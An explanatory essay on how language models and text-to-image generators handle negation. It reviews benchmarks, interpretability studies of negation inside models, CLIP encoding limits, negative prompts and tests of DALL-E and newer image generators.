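Accuracy can depend heavily on how a question is negated. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "must", with step-by-step reasoning turned off where possible. Some questions used a negative prefix ("Is it incorrect that...?") and others used "not" ("Is it not correct that...?"). Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not", although both versions had the same official answer.

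Hasan and colleagues point out that the version with "not" is ambiguous. Suppose a prompt states that Savir must be at the party and then asks, "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" Read literally, the answer is "no", because the claim is correct. But English speakers often use this form to invite agreement, and then the natural answer is "yes". Since these are yes/no questions, the second reading reverses the answer key, which makes it possible to rescore the results:

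| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid", official key | The same answers, reversed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |

For the first three models, the apparent collapse disappears. They seem to have treated the question as an invitation to agree and then answered about as well as before. Gemma 4 31B fits neither reading well. The ambiguity does not explain all the errors, however. Across all 29 models, accuracy on the same two question forms was about 69% without any negation, so even the unambiguous prefix lowered accuracy by around 16 percentage points. Many of the models were small, and the strongest did much better than the average.

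### Proofs that depend on correct negation

AI systems have also produced long proofs that one misplaced "not" would invalidate. Early examples came from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI systems have since proved harder results.

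One of the problems asked for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers, and a proof must show that no other number qualifies. A number fails if the condition is false for at least one n. A proof that tried to show the condition is false for every n could not succeed, because the condition always holds for n = 1, as every whole number is a multiple of 1. Word association is a poor explanation for a correct proof of a new problem, so the result counts against any claim that neural networks *cannot* apply negation systematically.

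The AlphaProof result is weaker evidence of how often systems handle negation correctly. AlphaProof combines a neural network with a search for proofs, and when Lean's checker rejects a step, the system can try another. If a system handled a negation correctly 48% of the time and its attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.52⁵, or about 96%. A long search can include far more than five attempts, and Google DeepMind reported that some of the Olympiad problems took up to three days. Someone who asks a chatbot one question in English gets one attempt, usually with no checker. People also translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and formal notation makes the scope of every negation explicit, unlike English.

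### What happens inside the models

If models can apply "not" but often don't, their internal activity may show why. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues studied six open models using 648 pairs of prompts. One pair was "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". The models preferred the right answer on 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones.

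However, adding "not" moved the odds in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs for every model. For example, "frog" might be 20 times as probable as "mammal" in the affirmative prompt but only twice as probable in the negated one. The model would still answer the negated prompt incorrectly, but "not" would have shifted its probabilities toward the right answer. Premise 3, that networks respond to a negated sentence as they do to the affirmative one, can therefore be true of a model's top answer but false of its probabilities.

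To find out what was suppressing the right answer, Zhou and colleagues disabled part of the network. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and attention heads in each layer bring information from earlier words to the current position. From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers let the current position draw only on itself and on the first token, which carries no useful content. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. These figures are for the best layer in each model, so they are somewhat optimistic. But removing parts of a network would not normally improve its answers unless those parts were causing errors. Here, the late attention heads were promoting words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog".

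The researchers then looked at whether the earlier layers reach the right answer by suppression, which lowers the scores of words related to "amphibian", or by construction, which builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that raises the scores of suitable alternatives. They translated the output of the middle layers directly into words, and found that "not gas" promoted "solid" and "not in Asia" promoted "America". Words that fitted the negated phrase appeared in more than 80% of examples, while suppressed words related to the original concept appeared in just over 30%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models do both but rely more on construction. The 80% figure comes from a lenient test, since an example counted if one suitable word was among the top ten in any of nine layers.

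Yoon and colleagues give a less favorable account. Working mainly with Gemma 3 12B, they measured the average change that negation made to the model's internal state just before it answered. Subtracting this average from the state on a negated question restored the answer to the version without "not" in up to 48.6% of cases, which suggests that one common signal carries much of the effect of "not". The evidence was weaker in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the subtraction had almost no effect at the layer they used for their main comparison.

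When Gemma is asked what is *not* the capital of Spain, the negation signal has two main effects. Some attention heads take less information from "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid", and certain neurons promote a default answer of the right kind, such as "Paris". "Paris" is correct here, but the default stays much the same whatever the original answer was, so the model can wrongly give it when asked what is *not* the capital of France.

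These processes were also active when the model repeated its answer, but more weakly. In successful cases, one head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%, but in failures it fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. When the researchers doubled the changes in 256 selected neurons, 41.4% of the failed answers no longer matched the original. Weak correction is therefore at least part of the cause of the failures. A direct test did not show that the model retrieved the original answer more strongly in failures, so the link with confidence remains unexplained.

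Zhou and colleagues argue that negation fails because a separate shortcut overrides a sound process, while Yoon and colleagues argue that the process itself is too weak or favours the wrong word. Their different prompts may explain some of this disagreement. "Not a gas" has natural alternatives that a model can represent, but "not Madrid" could mean almost any other city.

Both accounts bear on premise 4, that networks follow associations and have no dependable operation for "not". The same components respond to "not" across many different sentences, which is evidence that something in the network corresponds to it. But associations can still determine the output, which supports the claim that the operation isn't dependable. Yoon and colleagues' results also suggest that the network may not perform logical negation, which would use the original answer to determine what to exclude.

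Training can strengthen the process without changing the architecture. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to make larger corrections when it was more confident in its original answer. Its answer change rate rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on the dataset used for training and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five, with little loss on general tests. Ordinary training on suitable alternative answers gave similar overall rates but made the model depend more on its favourite answers. When the favourite was also the original answer, the answer change rate fell from 34.2% to 18.8%. A high average can therefore hide failures in the cases where the model has to work out what "not" excludes.

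Neither study tests scope in much depth, because the questions and templates make it fairly obvious what is negated. Yanaka and Yamamoto test it more thoroughly on real reviews, where Qwen3-4B's uneven scores look worse when compared with their simple baseline. The model beat the baseline by about 20 percentage points at copying out the negated words but fell 24 points below it when asked for only the last of those words. It scored zero when it had to mark each word as inside or outside the scope. Even at finding the negative word itself, it scored 64.3% against the baseline's 64.7%.

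## Image generators asked to leave something out

In most recent image generators, one network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers, and a second network draws a picture that fits them. When a generator draws something the prompt excluded, the error could come from either network or from a chatbot that rewrote the prompt beforehand.

### How "no elephant" produces an elephant

The problem starts with captions, which usually describe what a picture shows and seldom what it lacks. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of errors in image generation, reports that explicit negation appears in about 0.4% of captions in COCO, 0.6% in LAION-400M and 2.5% in CC12M. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Another elephant in the room* (2025) adds that people normally caption a picture of an empty room "an empty room". If a caption mentions elephants, the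 picture may well contain one, even if the caption jokingly denies it.

CLIP, whose text encoder many image generators use, was trained on 400 million captioned images. It represents each caption and each image as a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and training moved a caption's point towards its own image and away from other images. Encoding "elephant" helped a great deal with this, because the word separates a few images from all the rest. The word "no" was rare and seldom changed which image was the right match, so encoding it helped very little.

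Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) report in *SpaceVLM* that CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to captions for a fish with coral and a fish without coral. They also tested CLIP on COCO images with four captions each. When the correct caption was a statement that something was absent from the image, CLIP chose it 6.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The drawing network usually works by diffusion. It starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the encoding of the prompt, until a picture emerges. If the word "no" changes the encoding only slightly, the encoding of "a room with no elephant" lies close to those of pictures of rooms with elephants, and the network draws a room with an elephant.

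A generator can also draw the unwanted object because the scene usually contains it. In *Negation without Confusion*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that generators could leave bread out of a room but often failed to leave it out of a bakery. A generator would probably draw bread if the prompt said only "a bakery", so the word "bread" in the prompt may not be the cause of this failure. Asking for a room without an elephant is a cleaner test, since few pictures of rooms contain one.

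### Why a negative prompt works

Many generators have a second text box for a "negative prompt", where the user types "elephant" without any "no". At each step, the network computes one change to the picture for the prompt and another for the negative prompt. The software then combines them:

change = v(negative) + w × (v(prompt) − v(negative))

Here v is the proposed change and w is the guidance scale, a setting with a typical value of 7.5. Suppose the negative prompt would make the picture 1 unit more elephant-like, and the prompt "a room" would make it 0.2 units more elephant-like. The combined change is 1 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 1) = −5, which moves the picture away from elephants.

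When a user types "elephant" in the negative-prompt box, the encoder only has to represent "elephant". The user has already interpreted the "no" by choosing that box, and the software does the subtraction. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not count negative prompts as a test of whether a model follows a written negation. Negative prompts also can't easily target one object. For "a red cup on a table that isn't red", typing "red" in the negative-prompt box would discourage red in the cup as well as the table.

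### Tests of DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

The early tests were small and their results varied. In 2022, Marcus and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for a couple caught in a downpour "with no umbrellas", and two of the ten images showed them under an umbrella. When they asked for an oil painting of the same scene, five of ten images had umbrellas. In another run with nearly the same wording, eight did.

Later that year, Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) gave DALL-E 2 five prompts with negation and scored four images for each:

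| Prompt | Correct images |
|---|---|
| "A tall woman without a handbag" | 0% |
| A man with two sweaters, one red and one blue, who "is not wearing the former" | 0% |
| "A rainy street without cars" | 50% |
| "A boy with a green t-shirt without red buttons" | 75% |
| "A tall tree, not green or black" | 0% |

The average is 25%, but not every failure concerns negation. The sweater images failed because none showed the two sweaters the prompt asked for. Trees are nearly always green, so the last prompt resembles the bakery without bread. The handbag is the clearest case of a negation failure.

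DALL-E 2 did even worse on some prompts with no negative word. It averaged 5% on passives such as "The plate was broken by the woman" and 20% on clauses joined by "and". These scores support the paper's broader claim that DALL-E 2 lacked compositionality, but the low negation scores may therefore have had little to do with the word "not".

Leivada and colleagues contrasted DALL-E 2 with children, who understand such negations at ages 3 to 5. The comparison is uneven because the children only have to understand the sentences, while the model has to draw them. A later study of DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, *A comparative investigation of compositional syntax and semantics in DALL·E* (2025), has the same problem, even though it took its prompts from comprehension tests for children aged 2 to 7.

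In *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) ran a larger test of image generation, mostly on DALL-E 3, and had 178 people judge the images. The negation prompts asked for a photorealistic image of "something that is not a" potato, sheep or one of four other things. Negation was among the categories with the worst results, along with numbers above three.

ChatGPT normally rewrote prompts before DALL-E 3 drew them. When Conwell and colleagues told it not to change the prompts, judges accepted an average of 12.3% of the images, compared with 40.7% when it rewrote the prompts freely. The 12.3% figure may be too high, because the researchers say that these prompts invariably produced the object they were meant to exclude.

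The rewrites help show which component failed. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT replaced the forbidden object with another (a potato with an apple, for example) in 13% of cases, still mentioned the object but suggested alternatives in 71%, and left the request more or less unchanged in 16%. They expected the replacements to succeed almost always and the unchanged requests to fail almost always. If they were right, the requests that mentioned the object alongside alternatives must have succeeded a little over a third of the time to produce the 40.7% average.

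Many rewrites in that group asked for something that was not X, "for example" Y or Z, and DALL-E 3 drew X, Y and Z together. ChatGPT had preserved the meaning of the request but had written a prompt that DALL-E 3 couldn't follow. If a user asks such a system for a room with no elephant, an elephant in the image is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot misunderstood "no". An image without one is equally weak evidence that the image model understood "no", because the chatbot may have deleted the word "elephant" from the prompt.

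### The elephant pictures

In the February 2024 post about elephants, Marcus admitted that the failure "doesn't always replicate". But he said it was easy enough to reproduce, and that a reworded prompt had also failed on his first and only try. He granted that clever users could get rid of the elephants with elaborate prompts, but for him the question was "whether the systems reliably deliver what they are asked for".

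That is a reasonable standard for a product, and a workaround doesn't meet it. But the post doesn't report how often the systems failed or separate a chatbot's errors from an image model's, a distinction that matters for any conclusion about how neural networks represent meaning.

The error was still easy to find a year later. In March 2025, Language Log posted an example in which ChatGPT included elephants when asked for an empty room with "absolutely NO elephants". One reader tried the same prompt in Microsoft's Copilot and got a tiny elephant. After a complaint, its reply contained an apology and a bigger elephant. Another reader kept complaining until Copilot produced an empty room with an elephant outside the window.

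That same month, Google and OpenAI released generators with a different design. The business professor Ethan Mollick described the change in *No elephants*, a One Useful Thing post named for the new generators' ability to leave elephants out. Previously, a language model sent a text prompt to a separate, less intelligent image system, which added elephants because the prompt mentioned them. In the new design, the language model produces the image directly, one token at a time, much as it writes a sentence.

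Success on the well-known elephant prompt is good evidence that the failure is not a permanent limit of neural networks, but it is little evidence that image generators can reliably leave things out.

### Larger tests from late 2026

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, compared pictures from paired prompts. One pair was "A tiger is present in a dense jungle clearing" and "The tiger is absent from the dense jungle clearing". Three recognition models rate how likely it is that each picture contains the tiger, from 0 to 1, and the benchmark takes the median. Its score, the Negation Sensitivity Index, is

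NSI = R⁺ − R⁻

where R⁺ is the rating for the positive prompt and R⁻ the rating for the negated one. Ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 give an NSI of 0.8. A generator that draws the tiger both times scores about 0, but so does one that never draws it. A negative score means that the tiger was more evident when the prompt excluded it.

| Generator | NSI | Clear success | Clearly present both times | Too weakly drawn to label |
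|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 0.038 | 0.29% | 15.5% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.031 | 0.06% | 13.0% | 74.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.020 | 0.03% | 16.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.093 | 1.58% | 11.4% | 62.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 0.090 | 1.95% | 7.7% | 71.4% |

The first three are open models, which anyone can download. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 3.5 times their average. Midjourney v7, tested on a smaller set, did no better than the open models.

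The scores are so low partly because they include the items in the last column, which have an R⁺ below 0.7. For the open models, these items had an average NSI between 0.004 and 0.017, which pulls the overall score towards zero. Their low R⁺ is often due to the recognition models rather than the pictures. CLIP, one of the three, rates nearly everything at about 0.6, so the median can reach 0.7 only if both of the others rate the object that high.

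People who judged images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 still saw the excluded thing in 87.3% of the pictures from negated prompts. They counted 6.2% of the pairs as full successes, compared with 0.5% under the benchmark's automatic scoring. The benchmark therefore understates success, but its main finding holds for these two generators. The human study did not include the closed models.

Complete inversion, in which the object appears only when the prompt excludes it, occurred in 5 of about 456,000 tests of the open models and in none of the closed ones. The definition makes such cases hard to find, because it requires an R⁺ of 0.3 or less and very few items score that low. But people also found only 3 cases in 600, so inversion seems rare. The caption explanation predicts this, because if "no" barely changes the encoding, the picture should stay much the same.

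The form of the negation also mattered. FLUX.2 scored 0.058 when a different word expressed the contrast, such as "dirty" for "clean", but 0.027 for phrases such as "no streetlights". A model can learn "dirty" as a single word, but it has to combine "no" with whatever follows.

Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven configurations of open models on prompts that negate a property or relation, such as "a non-red cup". An image passes only if the cup is there, so a generator can't succeed by leaving it out. The automatic verdicts also match human ones better. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.72, against 0.09 for the T2I-NSI labels. (The gap is partly due to T2I-NSI using five labels instead of two.)

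Accuracy on colours fell from 85.0% for positive prompts to 31.3% for negated ones. A generator that drew "a non-red cup" exactly as it drew "a red cup" would have scored at most 15%, so the negation had some effect. For "near" and "far from", accuracy hardly changed, from 45.8% to 43.2%, but a generator that ignored "not" could have scored up to 54.2%, so the smaller drop does not indicate better handling of negation. Across the whole test, 41.5% of failed statements failed because the image showed what the prompt had forbidden.

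Janus-Pro-7B and BLIP3-o NEXT, the two models that build images at least partly token by token, had the highest accuracy on a single negated statement, at 54.8% and 48.7% respectively. This gives Mollick's explanation some support. However, Janus-Pro-7B scored only 55.2% on a single positive statement, so some of its successes with negation may be accidental.

Neither benchmark establishes how the best generators of late 2026 behave, because Elfatairy and colleagues tested no closed models and the three closed models in T2I-NSI all date from 2025.

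### Missing data, poor encoding or the wrong architecture

Vatsa and colleagues, who also worked on T2I-NSI, attribute the failures to both the shortage of negated captions and the models' architecture. They argue that attention is unsuited to all-or-nothing logic because it weights information on a continuous scale, and that scaling will not fix the problem. Repairs that change only one part of a generator partly test this explanation.

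Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues put several versions of CLIP into the same generator, GALIP, and tested each version on 107 negated prompts. An image had to show what the prompt included and omit what it excluded.

| Text encoder | Ordinary encoding | Altered encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 27.3% | 59.7% |
| CLIP-NegFull, retrained on negated captions | 39.7% | 61.8% |
| NegationCLIP, retrained on negated captions | 44.5% | 58.6% |
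| ConCLIP, retrained on negated captions | 11.0% | 48.2% |

Better training data helped two of the retrained encoders. ConCLIP did worse because the generator often failed to draw the things it was supposed to include.

Altering the encoding doesn't require retraining CLIP. A language model splits "a dog but not on grass" into "a dog" and "grass", CLIP encodes each part, and a formula finds a direction close to the first and away from the second. This more than doubled the original CLIP's score without changing the drawing network, so the encoding must have caused many of the failures. But the language model, rather than CLIP, interprets "not" when it splits the sentence, just as the user does when filling in a negative prompt.

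Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues argue that retraining could never be enough, because no single point can stand for everything that is "not a cat", although the altered encoding is itself a single point. Their proof shows that images without cats can't all score above zero, but separating them from images with cats doesn't require that. A point opposite "cat" could give cats strongly negative scores and everything else scores near zero.

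Other repairs had mixed results. Park and colleagues used extra prompts to find and remove the part of an encoding tied to the unwanted object. This raised an automatic accuracy score from 0.46 to 0.60 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.66 to 0.84 in FLUX.1. But when Elfatairy and colleagues put NegationCLIP into Stable Diffusion 1.5, overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. That generator correctly depicted just 36.1% of single positive statements, so a better encoding of "not" could achieve little on its own.

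These results support the survey's point about data and weaken its case against the architecture, since existing drawing networks can often omit an object when given a better encoding. They don't refute that case, because even the best combination in GALIP satisfied the whole prompt only 62.3% of the time, although it drew the wanted things in 98% of images. The claim about scaling is harder to test because companies keep some of their methods secret, as One Useful Thing notes. GPT-Image-1.5 clearly beat the open models, but its advantage could come from size, training data or design.
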